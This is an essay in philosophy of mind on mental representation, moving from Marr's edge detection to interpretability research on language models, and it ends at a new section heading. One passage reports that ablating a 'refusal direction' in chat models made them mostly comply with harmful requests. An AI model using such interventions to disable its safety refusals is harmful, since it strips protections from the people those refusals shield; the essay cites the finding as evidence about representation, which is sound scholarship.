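In a simple example, eight neighbouring points lie in a row across the image on the woman's retina. The first four receive light from the dark table, at a brightness of 20, and the last four from the cup, at 60. In 1980 Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed that the visual system blurs the image and then finds where the blurred brightness changes most steeply.

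To blur the row, we can replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Marr's own weights follow a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian, and these three are a crude version of it. Next, for each point, we add the blurred values on either side and subtract twice the blurred value at the point itself. This gives the second difference, which is positive where the slope is increasing and negative where it is decreasing. If the row continues unchanged at both ends, the results are:

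| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Blurred | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The second difference changes sign between points 4 and 5, where the cup begins. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing. A real image varies in two directions, so he used the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives in both. The filter computes ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the image, G is the Gaussian, ∗ stands for blurring and ∇² is the Laplacian.

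Blurring removes fine flicker. If the table's values alternated between 20 and 24, they would all become 22. Gentle shading, such as 20, 25, 30, 35, has second differences of zero, so it doesn't produce a zero-crossing either. If we blur the original row twice, the zero-crossing stays between points 4 and 5. Marr relied on zero-crossings that appear in the same place at several amounts of blur, which usually correspond to something physical in the scene.

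### What each step needs

The arithmetic has nothing to do with cups. If the eight numbers were the loudness of a sound at successive moments, the same sums would find the moment when a noise began. A theory of vision needs more than this:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The filter blurs the values and produces a zero-crossing. | Mathematics, and a way of pairing states of the cells with numbers |
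| The zero-crossing marks a sharp change in the light. | A link between those states and light on the retina |
| The zero-crossing marks an edge. | Facts about the scene: sharp changes in light usually come from the boundaries of objects, or from changes in surface or illumination |
| Later stages locate the cup. | Processing that depends on the zero-crossing |
| The response is right if there is an edge and wrong if there is only a shadow. | A standard of correctness, and perhaps aboutness |

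If the first four points lay in a sharp shadow on an evenly coloured table, the numbers could be the same, and the filter would compute the same result. So the mathematics doesn't determine whether the response is a mistake. Only the last step seems to need aboutness, and philosophers disagree about whether it belongs in the theory.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan (*Deflating Mental Representation*, 2025) takes a deflationary view of content. Marr's filter is one of the two main examples in her *How to Think about Mental Content*. She thinks the theory itself assigns the filter only mathematical content. A system adds if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that, for example, the state paired with 2 followed by the state paired with 3 causes the state paired with 5. Likewise, to say that the cells compute Marr's function is just to treat their inputs and outputs as standing for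 the function's arguments and values.

In her other example, a woman reaches for a cup. If her hand is at (10, 5) and the cup is at (40, 25), her brain can find the movement she needs by subtracting the first position from the second, which gives (30, 20). A sailor who knows where her ship and some buried treasure lie relative to her home port can plot her course by the same subtraction. One mathematical description applies to the reach and the voyage.

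According to Egan, contents like "edge" belong to a gloss on the theory, which shows how the mathematics helps to explain the ability we started with, seeing what is where. She imagines a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism's states vary with shadows, and this helps the animals there to see. A textbook author who wants to sell to both planets says the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there want to know how they see edges. Egan's point is that "edge" was a convenient choice for local readers, not a finding of the theory.

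Noam Chomsky goes further and says that nothing like "representation of" figures in Marr's theory. Egan thinks this view counts too many states as representations, since an intelligent system has all sorts of intermediate states. She also thinks it leaves Chomsky with no way to show that the theory explains seeing.

Egan treats the fact that sharp changes in light usually correspond to boundaries as part of the theory, because without it we could not explain why the computation helps anyone to see. This suits phenomenal intentionality theorists who deny that the edge state is about anything, since Egan includes facts about what the state tracks in the theory but confines talk of aboutness to the gloss.

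Mathematical content requires only a pairing of states with numbers. Cells can therefore have it even though they can't track numbers, since numbers don't cause them to fire. We can also pair the heights of a column of mercury with numbers, and nobody concludes that the mercury is about the number 20 in the way a thought can be.

Egan's view is harder to reconcile with the claim that unconscious states get their content from conscious ones. Horgan and Graham suggested in 2012 that conscious states act as "anchor points". They hoped that only one assignment of contents to all of a person's states would both respect what her conscious states are about and make the whole system rational. Egan replies that scientists do not assign contents in this way. Gallistel, for example, studied how desert ants forage and where they go wrong, and attributed to them a representation of their position without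 asking what they feel. This is a good objection if the suggestion is meant to describe scientific method, but Horgan and Graham could still say that conscious states fix the contents, even if scientists discover those contents in another way.

Other philosophers think that Egan leaves too much out of the theory. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts two of her requirements: scientists must identify states partly by their content, and a natural relation, rather than the scientists' convenience, must fix that content. He argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets both. On his account, what the cells represent depends on how they encode faces and on how the rest of the system decodes their activity. If he is right, some of the content that Egan treats as gloss belongs in the theory. But encoding and decoding are kinds of tracking and functional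 role, so a phenomenal intentionality theorist can accept that they help explain face recognition and still deny that they amount to aboutness.

Representational talk can help research even if it is only a gloss. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond imagines finding a computer on a beach. We would probably describe its circuits as representing 1s and 0s, because this lets us use what we know about logic to model how the circuits affect one another. Researchers have modelled a pin-and-slot device in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, by treating it as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. Richmond thinks representational talk helps us model the brain in the same way, and that we can see how it helps without first deciding what representation is.

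### Does accuracy explain success?

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), gives content a larger role than Egan does. He starts with a task, such as grasping objects, that evolution, learning or a similar process has made a system good at performing. The system's internal states are related to the world in ways that it can use to perform the task. Some of these relations are correlations, and others are similarities in structure, like those between a map and the place it shows. Shea thinks a state's content comes from the relations that explain how the system performs the task. He can then explain the system's successes by correct representation and its failures by misrepresentation.

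Suppose the woman's edge state guides her hand 100 times. In 90 cases there is an edge and she grasps something, and in the other 10 there is only a shadow and she grasps nothing. If the state's content is "edge", it was accurate exactly when she succeeded. If its content is "sharp change in the light", it was accurate all 100 times, so its accuracy doesn't explain why some of her reaches failed. On Shea's view, the state's correlation with changes in the light explains her grasping only indirectly, because those changes correlate with edges.

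*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) gives a related reason for talking about representation. A long causal chain runs from the rim of the cup through the light and the retina to the cells. Saying that the cells represent an edge gives neuroscientists a convenient way to justify discussing the rim and ignoring the links in between. Shea's account suggests that the rim deserves this attention because it is what the woman has to grasp.

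A phenomenal intentionality theorist can use the same explanation. On 90 occasions the state occurred where there was an edge, and on 10 it did not, which is why the woman succeeded 90 times and failed 10 times. This explanation refers to the state, the edge and the task, but not to aboutness. Shea would say that he has explained what the state's aboutness consists in. As Richmond notes, Shea introduces his project by asking how mental representations get their aboutness. But the woman's reaches don't show that he has explained it, because the explanation works whether or not we add the word "aboutness".

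Mendelovici's cases of reliable misrepresentation, such as the car that looks red but isn't, suggest that tracking may sometimes explain success better than accuracy does. If such cases exist, the match between the state and some useful condition explains the success, and the state need not be about that condition.

### The hard problem of content

The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin explain basic forms of thinking by how organisms engage with their surroundings, not by what the organisms represent. They pose a "hard problem of content" for anyone who builds content out of correlations. Content has conditions under which it is true or accurate, and since correlations have no such conditions, anyone who takes this approach has to explain where those conditions come from.

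Like proponents of the phenomenal intentionality theory, Hutto and Myin deny that tracking is enough for content. But they also think that much perceptual experience has no content. They connect content with language and shared practices, so on their view adding a felt character to the edge state would not give it content.

It is also unclear whether a representation's content has any causal effect. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, repeats the example of an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the sound breaks the glass and would have done so whatever the words meant. Similarly, the edge cells affect other cells by firing, and what the firing represents seems to make no difference at that moment.

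Fred Dretske answered that content can explain why a system has the connections it has. Suppose a farm worker has an internal state that cows usually trigger, though horses sometimes do too. When it occurs, he fetches a milking stool. On a given morning, the state's physical properties set him in motion. But the state leads him to the stool rather than a saddle because fetching the stool was useful in the past when a cow was there. Rupert uses this idea to defend representations against Ramsey and against Hutto and Myin.

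He also thinks that Ramsey's complaint that detectors are everywhere proves too much. Electrostatic forces are everywhere too, and biologists still rely on them when they explain how cells copy DNA. A common ingredient can do a special job as part of a special system. Rupert holds that a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions:

1. It belongs to a system that explains intelligent behaviour.
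2. It helps to guide behaviour towards the very thing it tracks.
3. Its role depends on distinctively cognitive processing, such as a process that adjusts connections in response to errors.

The edge cells seem to do well by this standard. Rupert points out that, unlike a tap below the knee, they do not trigger one fixed response. They contribute to seeing a table, and the person who sees it might put a cup on it or push it against a door to keep intruders out.

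This is a good reply to the claim that detectors explain nothing, and it gives cognitive scientists a more interesting kind of representation than a thermostat has. But Rupert doesn't claim that his three conditions turn correlation into genuine aboutness. He takes no position on what representation is in general, and allows that the distinction between representational and non-representational things may not be deep. So a phenomenal intentionality theorist can accept all three conditions.

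Rupert also gives an example in which error plays an explanatory role. A man has an internal unit that tracks his acquaintance John, and one day he says "Hi, John" to Tom, a stranger. If we relabeled the unit "John or Tom", we would not have to call the greeting a mistake. But a model with this label would probably predict new cases badly, like a curve that passes through every past measurement and misses the next one. Scientists therefore have a reason to count the greeting as an error, but because that reason concerns prediction, it is equally available to someone who thinks the unit merely tracks John.

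### Could causal mediators do as well?

John Krakauer and William Ramsey question whether neuroscientists need even the weaker kind of representation. They criticize the approach to evidence in Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*. According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that explanations in terms of "causal mediators" offer the same benefits. We would then say that the cells' activity comes between the rim and the woman's grasp and helps produce the grasp, without saying that it represents anything.

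This may be enough for some purposes. If researchers want to know whether damage to the cells would make the woman clumsy, they only need to know that the cells are part of the causal chain. But the lens of her eye is also part of the chain, and the light passing through it also varies with the position of the rim. To explain why later stages respond to the cells as they do, we need to say more than that the cells are part of the chain. Krakauer and Ramsey seem to agree that something more would justify talk of representation, and suggest that the evidence should depend, for example, on how higher-level computations use the state.

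Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, replies that researchers can have evidence for representations besides correlations. In 1948 Edward Tolman inferred from how rats ran through mazes that they had cognitive maps. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded cells in the hippocampus that seemed to represent a rat's position and orientation. Aizawa compares Tolman's reasoning with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning work on nerve impulses. He argues that in both cases the scientists inferred something they hadn't observed because it would explain their observations.

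Tolman's inference is a good answer to anyone who thinks scientists should never posit things they can't observe, but it answers Krakauer and Ramsey less completely because they offer a rival explanation. Aizawa distinguishes inferring a hypothesis because it explains the evidence from having a theory of how to choose between rivals. To choose here, we would have to ask what a rat with a map can do that a rat with a chain of mediators can't. For instance, the rat with a map might take a new shortcut, as the robot in the corridor could. Such a shortcut would support structural representation, but it would not show that the map is about the maze in the way a thought is.

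*Neural Representations Observed*, by Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini, claims that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, so they don't need to infer them. Drayson (2025) disagrees in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*. An electrode can record cells that fire when an edge appears, and stimulating the cells can show what their activity does. But someone who calls the cells mediators rather than representations could accept every recording, so the recordings alone don't establish whether "representation" is the right description.

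### The same edge in different cells

Content might also help scientists group systems that work differently. Suppose the woman finds the rim of the cup from changes in brightness, a blind man finds it with his fingertips, and a robot finds it by measuring distances with a laser. They have different cells or circuits, and may do different calculations. But if we move the cup 10 centimetres to the left, all three will reach further to the left, and we can explain this in the same way for each by saying that it has a state that represents where the rim is.

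Tracking representation can support this explanation. In each case, an internal state varies with the rim's position and guides the hand or gripper to it. "Told it where the rim was" is a convenient way to describe this, and we don't need to decide whether the robot's state is really about the rim.

If we group systems by Egan's mathematical contents instead, Marr's filter belongs with a filter in the auditory system that computes the same function, and the man's fingertips are left out if he finds the rim by computing a different one. Both groupings are useful. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan discusses philosophers who think that a model explains an ability only to the extent that it reveals the causal structure of the underlying mechanism. They would want to know how each system finds the rim before accepting that we had explained much. But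 even a complete description of the three mechanisms would be easier to understand if it mentioned that they all track the same rim.

Tracking is less helpful when the thing represented doesn't exist. Suppose three children in different countries each leave out a biscuit for Father Christmas. It is natural to group them by what they believe, but their beliefs don't vary with anything Father Christmas does. They may all be tracking stories about him. Those stories explain how the children got the belief, but the children are leaving the biscuits for Father Christmas himself.

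### What people do for reasons

In *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, Morgan and Piccinini (2017) give the example of Suzy, who goes to Graceland because she wants to meet Elvis. Her desire caused the trip, and it also explains why the trip made sense from her point of view, even though Elvis is dead.

A tracking representation can help explain what caused Suzy's trip to Graceland. Records and photographs connect some state of her brain with Elvis, and that state leads her to buy a ticket. It is less clear that this explains why the trip made sense to her. If she didn't realise that the singer she admired was the man who had lived at Graceland, the same historical connection would give her no reason to go there. We need to know how she thinks of Elvis, which is what Searle meant by an aspect. A functional role theorist will say that the aspect comes from the way her desire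 combines with her beliefs, while a phenomenal intentionality theorist will say that it comes from her conscious thoughts.

The phenomenal answer is easiest to accept while Suzy is thinking about Elvis. On the way she may think only about traffic, yet she takes the turning to Graceland because she still wants to meet him. Someone who holds that only conscious states are about anything could say that her desire is now a disposition to have certain conscious thoughts, and that this disposition explains why she turns, much as a glass's fragility explains why it broke. This reply is reasonable, but it means that whatever is currently guiding her is not itself about Elvis. If people also solve problems unconsciously, defenders of this view will have more explanations of this kind to reinterpret.

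Early vision doesn't raise this difficulty, because zero-crossings are not anyone's reasons for acting. The woman reaches for the cup because she wants coffee. Her edge-detecting cells help explain how she reaches it, and tracking and functional role seem to be enough for that explanation. So the claim that science loses nothing is much more plausible for edge detection than for the psychology of thought and desire.

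Some scientists and philosophers hope to explain intentionality without appealing to consciousness. Morgan and Piccinini think cognitive neuroscience can do this. They accept that neural representations are real, but since plants have representations in the same sense, they don't think we can explain Suzy's desire just by finding a neural representation and giving it the content "meet Elvis". Researchers would have to identify a more specific kind of representation that explains the puzzling features of mental states, such as being directed at someone who no longer exists. If the phenomenal intentionality theory is true, no such kind will be enough unless the explanation also includes consciousness.

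Egan also expects a science of the mind to explain aboutness, so she thinks computational models should not include states that already have it in full. An explanation of meaning that started with meaningful states would assume what it was supposed to explain. This supports the claim that Marr's theory doesn't need aboutness in the edge cells, but it doesn't show that enough processing of this kind would produce an experience of a cup or a thought about one.

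## Are the features found inside neural networks tracking representations?

Researchers can study an artificial neural network in ways they can't study the woman's visual system as she looks at her cup. They can record how every unit in the network responds to an input, then change one unit's response and run the network again as if for the first time. Such a network is a program that learns a task by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, are one example. Interpretability researchers look inside them for "features", which seem to stand for things such as French text or a particular bridge.

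Like the edge state, a feature counts as a tracking representation only if later processing uses it. It is often fairly easy to show that a network's state carries information, but harder to show that the network uses that information.

### Activations, directions and interventions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using other numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. The list that a layer produces for a particular text is called an activation. In a large language model, the list contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example.

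Suppose the activation is (2, 1). A direction is another pair of numbers, such as (0.6, 0.8), which we can picture as an arrow of length 1. To read the activation along this direction, we take the dot product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Researchers can also intervene by changing the activation and letting the rest of the network run as usual.

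| Intervention | Activation | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) | Reading along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Steering: add three times the direction (0.6, 0.8) | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Ablation: remove whatever lies along (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.0 |

A further kind of intervention, patching, replaces all or part of an activation with one recorded from a different text.

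The last column doesn't change because the two directions are at right angles. Many researchers think that a network stores each concept along its own direction. But networks seem to store more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions can't all be at right angles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the common hypothesis that they are almost at right angles. If so, steering along one direction will slightly change the readings along others.

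### Finding features

One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a second program that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations alone (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). For example, researchers might label a thousand sentences as French or not French, record the network's activations for each one, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about whether a sentence is French.

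A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts that score high along one of these directions and try to say what those texts have in common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses this method is already committed to the theory that features lie along directions and that few of them are active at once.

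*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders worked on networks with billions of weights by mid-2024. It also lists known problems, including duplicate features and features that differ when researchers repeat the training from another random start. In "feature splitting", the number of features researchers find depends on the settings they choose. Williams and colleagues think this is worrying only if a network has a single correct division into parts. They suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes, much as biologists study both cells and organs.

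Williams and colleagues also complain that "feature" has two meanings. It sometimes means a direction inside the network (the vehicle) and sometimes the property that the direction is supposed to stand for (its content). The distinction matters for feature splitting. If one direction splits into three, researchers have found more vehicles but haven't yet shown that the network distinguishes three things in the world.

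### Information, use and misrepresentation

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate them, roughly as follows:

1. **Information.** The activations carry enough information about the property for a probe to succeed.
2. **Use.** The network uses this information in its task, so removing it makes the network do worse.
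3. **Misrepresentation.** By patching in activations from an input that has the property, researchers can make the network mistake an input that lacks it for one that has it.

A successful probe meets only the first test. Suppose that in the two-number example the reading along (0.6, 0.8) is high for every French sentence and low for every other sentence, but the next layer reads activations only along (0.8, −0.6). The probe will always be right, but the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. Steering and ablation along (0.6, 0.8) leave the next layer's reading at 1.0, so they don't change what the network does.

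This happens in real networks too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite cases in which a probe was very accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the network's behaviour. They think that a probe's ability to predict from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request shows only that refusal is "decodable" there, not that the layer represents it. Something earlier in the network might be causing both the activations and the refusal.

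An intervention can rule this out, but Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding too much from it. If ablating a direction stops a chatbot from refusing the requests researchers tried, it may not do the same for new ones, and other parts of the network may matter just as much. Steering can also push the activation to values it would never reach by itself. The chatbot might then behave oddly in ways that don't show what the direction normally does.

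The third test is weaker than its name suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take it to mean that representations "can be causally intervened on". A thermostat would pass all three tests. The length of its metal strip carries information about the temperature, the heating goes wrong without the strip, and warming the strip with a match can switch off the heating in a cold room. Ramsey would still call the strip a causal mediator, and a phenomenal intentionality theorist can still say that the warmed strip's state had an unusual cause but was not false.

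*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third test, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. It also objects that Harding's tests show only whether a network represents something for a given task, so their results are less general. Either way, the first two tests are enough to establish tracking representation.

### Single directions

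In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction connected with refusal in each of 13 chat models. They computed it by subtracting the model's average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. Removing the direction made the models mostly comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction carries information about the request and affects what the model does, so it passes the tests of information and use, at least for the kinds of request they tried.

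It is less clear what the direction tracks. It might be a detector for harmful requests that triggers a refusal. Or it might be a command to refuse, in which case Ward's account of commands would be more relevant than Ramsey's discussion of detectors. We can't easily tell which by steering, since a false alarm and a false command would both end in a refusal.

On either reading, only the amount of activation along one direction matters, so no map is needed. The same seems true of the earliest features researchers found. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges, much like the woman's edge cells. Barez and colleagues also mention work from 2015 and 2016 that found single units tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length.

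### The squares of a game board

The search for something more like a map began with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "D3, C5, F6". They gave it neither a board nor the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Goldstein and Levinstein, uses Othello-GPT to illustrate how probing can show that a language model carries information about a world beyond its text.

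Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that a probe would classify a black disc as white, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that could not arise in a real game. So the model used the states of the squares, not only remembered sequences of moves.

Their probes had to be more complicated than a single direction per square because they classified discs as black or white. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model instead tracked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they probed for "mine" and "yours", simple directions were enough.

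This is good evidence for 64 tracking representations, but perhaps not for a map. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, so the network has to use information about which squares are next to which. That information could be in the weights, which combine the readings for C4, D4 and E4 in the right way. The directions for neighbouring squares need not be close together or arranged like the board. If they aren't, the network has 64 detectors and some processing suited to the board's layout, which Ramsey might call tacit. The corridor robot was different because it subtracted one stored point from another, so the distances between its points mattered.

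### Days and months on a curve

More recent experiments have studied activations with an obvious shape. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged its activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. The months also formed a loop, while letters and ages lay along open curves.

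The shape matters for steering. Suppose January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). A straight line from January to July passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from all four months, while the path round the loop can pass through April. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along the curve, the model's answers passed smoothly through the days in between. When they moved activations in a straight line, the answers jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes favoured unrelated words.

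They also measured how much the model's answers differed from one another, taking into account the probability it gave to each possible answer. These differences matched distances along the curve of activations better than straight-line distances, as the following correlations show (1 would be a perfect match):

| Questions about | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
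| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found something similar for a model whose predictions form a bell curve. The researchers steered it from predictions centred on 300 towards ones centred on 700. With straight-line steering, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their centre reached 500, but steering along the curve of activations kept the spread about right.

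These are problems for anyone who thinks that a concept is always a single direction. The experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues show that the activation's position matters, but they don't clearly show that the network uses the relations between positions on the curve. They intervened at layer 28 of a network with 32 layers, when the network has probably done much of the work of finding the answer. The remaining layers might just compare the activation with a stored pattern for each day and give a higher probability to the closer ones. Moving along the curve would then produce Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in order, even if the network never calculated anything from the distance between Monday and Wednesday.

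### Counting characters

The best evidence that a network uses such relations comes from the more mundane task of predicting line breaks. Many texts, such as old emails, have lines of limited width, so a language model has to work out how many characters are left on the line and whether the next word will fit. This is easy for someone looking at the page, but the model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for words and parts of words.

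*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, places line breaks in text with a maximum line length. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, which ends with "also called", has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, because the word and the space before it bring the line to 46. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model has to start a new one.

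A simple probe predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. They think the curve is a compromise, because a single direction would make nearby counts hard to tell apart and 150 separate directions would be wasteful.

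When Gurnee and colleagues searched for features using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found ten that together covered the curve. One was active for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65. They compare these features to an animal's place cells. They treat the ten features and the single curve as two descriptions of the same thing, though someone who looked only at the features might think the network had ten detectors.

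They then tested whether the network uses the count. When they ablated the part of the activation that contains the curve, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line was about to end. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing just the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

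These two experiments show that the network uses its position on the curve, but a set of 150 detectors could give the same results. Evidence that it uses the curve's *shape* comes from the next step, where it compares the count with the line's width. This step relies on attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare the activation for one word with those for earlier words. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the count curve so that it lines up with a similar curve for the width.

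In a simplified version, both numbers are positions on a dial, with 2 degrees for each character. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. A head that turns every count forward by 16 degrees lines these two up, and also lines up a count of 72 with a width of 80. So a single rotation detects "8 characters left" for every width. Other heads use different rotations to detect other distances.

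If someone shuffled the counts, so that 42 was where 17 had been, each count would still have its own place, and a new probe could learn to read them. But no single rotation would find "8 characters left" any more. This is like scrambling the corridor robot's points, and unlike scrambling the lengths of a thermostat's strip. If Gurnee and colleagues are right about the heads, the network uses the relations among its states as well as the states themselves.

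The network could in principle use a table instead. The test texts had 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. A table that listed every width with every count up to that width would need 2,310 entries. Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, report Mann's more general result that for any set of states with a useful structure, there could be an unstructured set that carries just as much information. Mann suggests that the advantage of structure may be that it makes some problems easier to compute.

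The count can also go wrong without anyone changing the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found strings of characters, which they call "visual illusions", that interfere with the attention heads and disrupt the model's estimate of its position in the line. These illusions are more convincing cases of error than patched activations, because the mistake comes from the network's own processing of a text. The case is still incomplete by Gładziejewski's stricter standards. The network counts characters in a text it is currently processing, whereas the corridor robot could plan a route from another building. Neither the ablation nor the replacement tests whether the network can detect that its count is wrong.

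It is also unclear how far the curve extends. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined a similar curve in three versions of a model: the original, one with extra training on line breaking, and one with extra training on the shape of the curve. For counts from 20 to 300, the activations of all three fitted the expected curve poorly, with R² values of 0.18, 0.19 and 0.34. The third version fitted best, but its line-breaking error was 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for the version trained on line breaking, so a better fit doesn't necessarily mean better performance.

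### Mallory on vehicles

The philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks we should not expect a single answer about what kind of representations these networks contain. In *Representation in LLMs*, he suggests that some contents belong to directions and others to the distances between activations. He also separates what a network stores in its weights from what it represents in its activations while processing a text. Some of the vehicles that carry content are like names, in that the relations between them mean nothing. For example, a model might give "cat" the code number 4,012 and "dog" the number 87.

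Mallory also distinguishes *analogue* structure from *structural* representation. A set of states has analogue structure if relations among the states mirror relations in the world. This can be useful even if the network never calculates with those relations. For example, if the activation for Wednesday is slightly off, the model may output "Thursday", which is a smaller mistake than "Sunday". The states are structural representations only if some operation uses the relations. He thinks attention heads can do this because they calculate dot products between activations, whereas some older kinds of network had no operation for comparing their states in this way.

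This fits the experiments well. The weekday curve has analogue structure, but we don't yet know whether anything uses it. The character curve seems to have analogue structure that the model does use. Attention heads compare activations all the time, but they don't necessarily use every relation between them. A head calculates one particular dot product after its weights have transformed the activations, and the result may not depend on a pattern that is obvious to a researcher. We have to look at what the head does with the curve, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

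### Klein on formats

In *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), Colin Klein agrees that language models represent the world, but thinks they use a much simpler format than people do. For Klein, a representation's format depends on what one can do with it and what stays the same when one does it. One can put milk before eggs on a shopping list, but not in a mathematical set, which has no order. Adding milk to a set that already contains it also changes nothing. A family tree has more structure than either, since one person can have several children and each child has two parents.

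His argument is roughly this:

1. Human thought and language need formats with more structure than a list.
2. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, support at most formats with the structure of a list.
3. So transformers do not process language in the format that people use.

Klein doesn't deny that transformers represent complicated things, but to have the format of a tree, a system needs operations that keep the relations consistent. A photograph of a family tree contains the same information as a genealogist's database, yet one can't add a child to the photograph and then ask who its cousins are. Klein archived the paper as a draft in August 2025, saying he was not entirely happy with it but stood by the general argument.

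Klein calls list-like formats "linear", but this use of the word is unrelated to the view that concepts are directions. A network could have curved activations and still have a list-like format. The counting curve is an example, because the numbers from 1 to 150 come in a single order, so even a network that uses the whole curve needs only a list. Klein could therefore accept everything that Gurnee and colleagues found.

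The second step is harder to assess. Klein allows that people can build complicated formats out of simple ones, as programmers do when they make a family tree out of lists, and a neural network might learn to do this in training. Wurgaft and colleagues also studied tasks in which a language model learns a network of connected points from its prompt. Finding attention heads that calculate with those connections, as the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to calculate with distances along the line, would count against Klein's view. Finding activations that resemble the network of points would not be enough, because the resemblance wouldn't show that the model calculates with the connections.

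### Which features qualify?

| What researchers have found | Is it a tracking representation? | Does the network use its structure? |
|---|---|---|
| A property that a probe can read, with no intervention | Not shown | Not shown |
| A feature from a sparse autoencoder that only has a label | Not shown | Not shown |
| The refusal direction | Yes, on the requests tested | No structure is needed |
| The squares of the Othello board | Yes | Unclear, since the layout may be only in the weights |
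| Weekdays and months on a curve | Yes | Not clearly |
| Character counts on a curve | Yes | Probably, if the account of the attention heads is right |

Most features that researchers have named are probably in the first two rows, because training a probe or labeling a direction is much easier than finding out how the network uses the feature. Labels can also be misleading. Joshi and colleagues mention that automated methods for scoring labels can give high scores even to random structure.

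For now, the last row is a better example of unconscious structural representation than the woman's edge cells. It should also be easier to test, because researchers could shuffle the counts on the curve and see where the lines break.

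## Could a neural network's internal states be genuinely about anything?

Suppose a language model has a feature that is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and later layers use it to predict words such as "San Francisco". The feature then seems to be a tracking representation of the bridge, or at least of something connected with it. Phenomenal intentionality theorists must hold that if the network has no experience, such features have no original intentionality, however well they track.

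The theory leaves open whether any network has experience. Even if one did, its bridge feature might not be about the bridge. Some phenomenal intentionality theorists deny that the edge cells of the woman looking at her cup are about an edge, even though she is conscious. Likewise, a conscious network's bridge feature might merely help to produce its experiences.

The conditional also allows for derived intentionality, at least on the moderate version of the theory. The feature might get its content from people, perhaps those who wrote the network's training texts, as a sentence in a guidebook does.

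### Meaning without an interpreter

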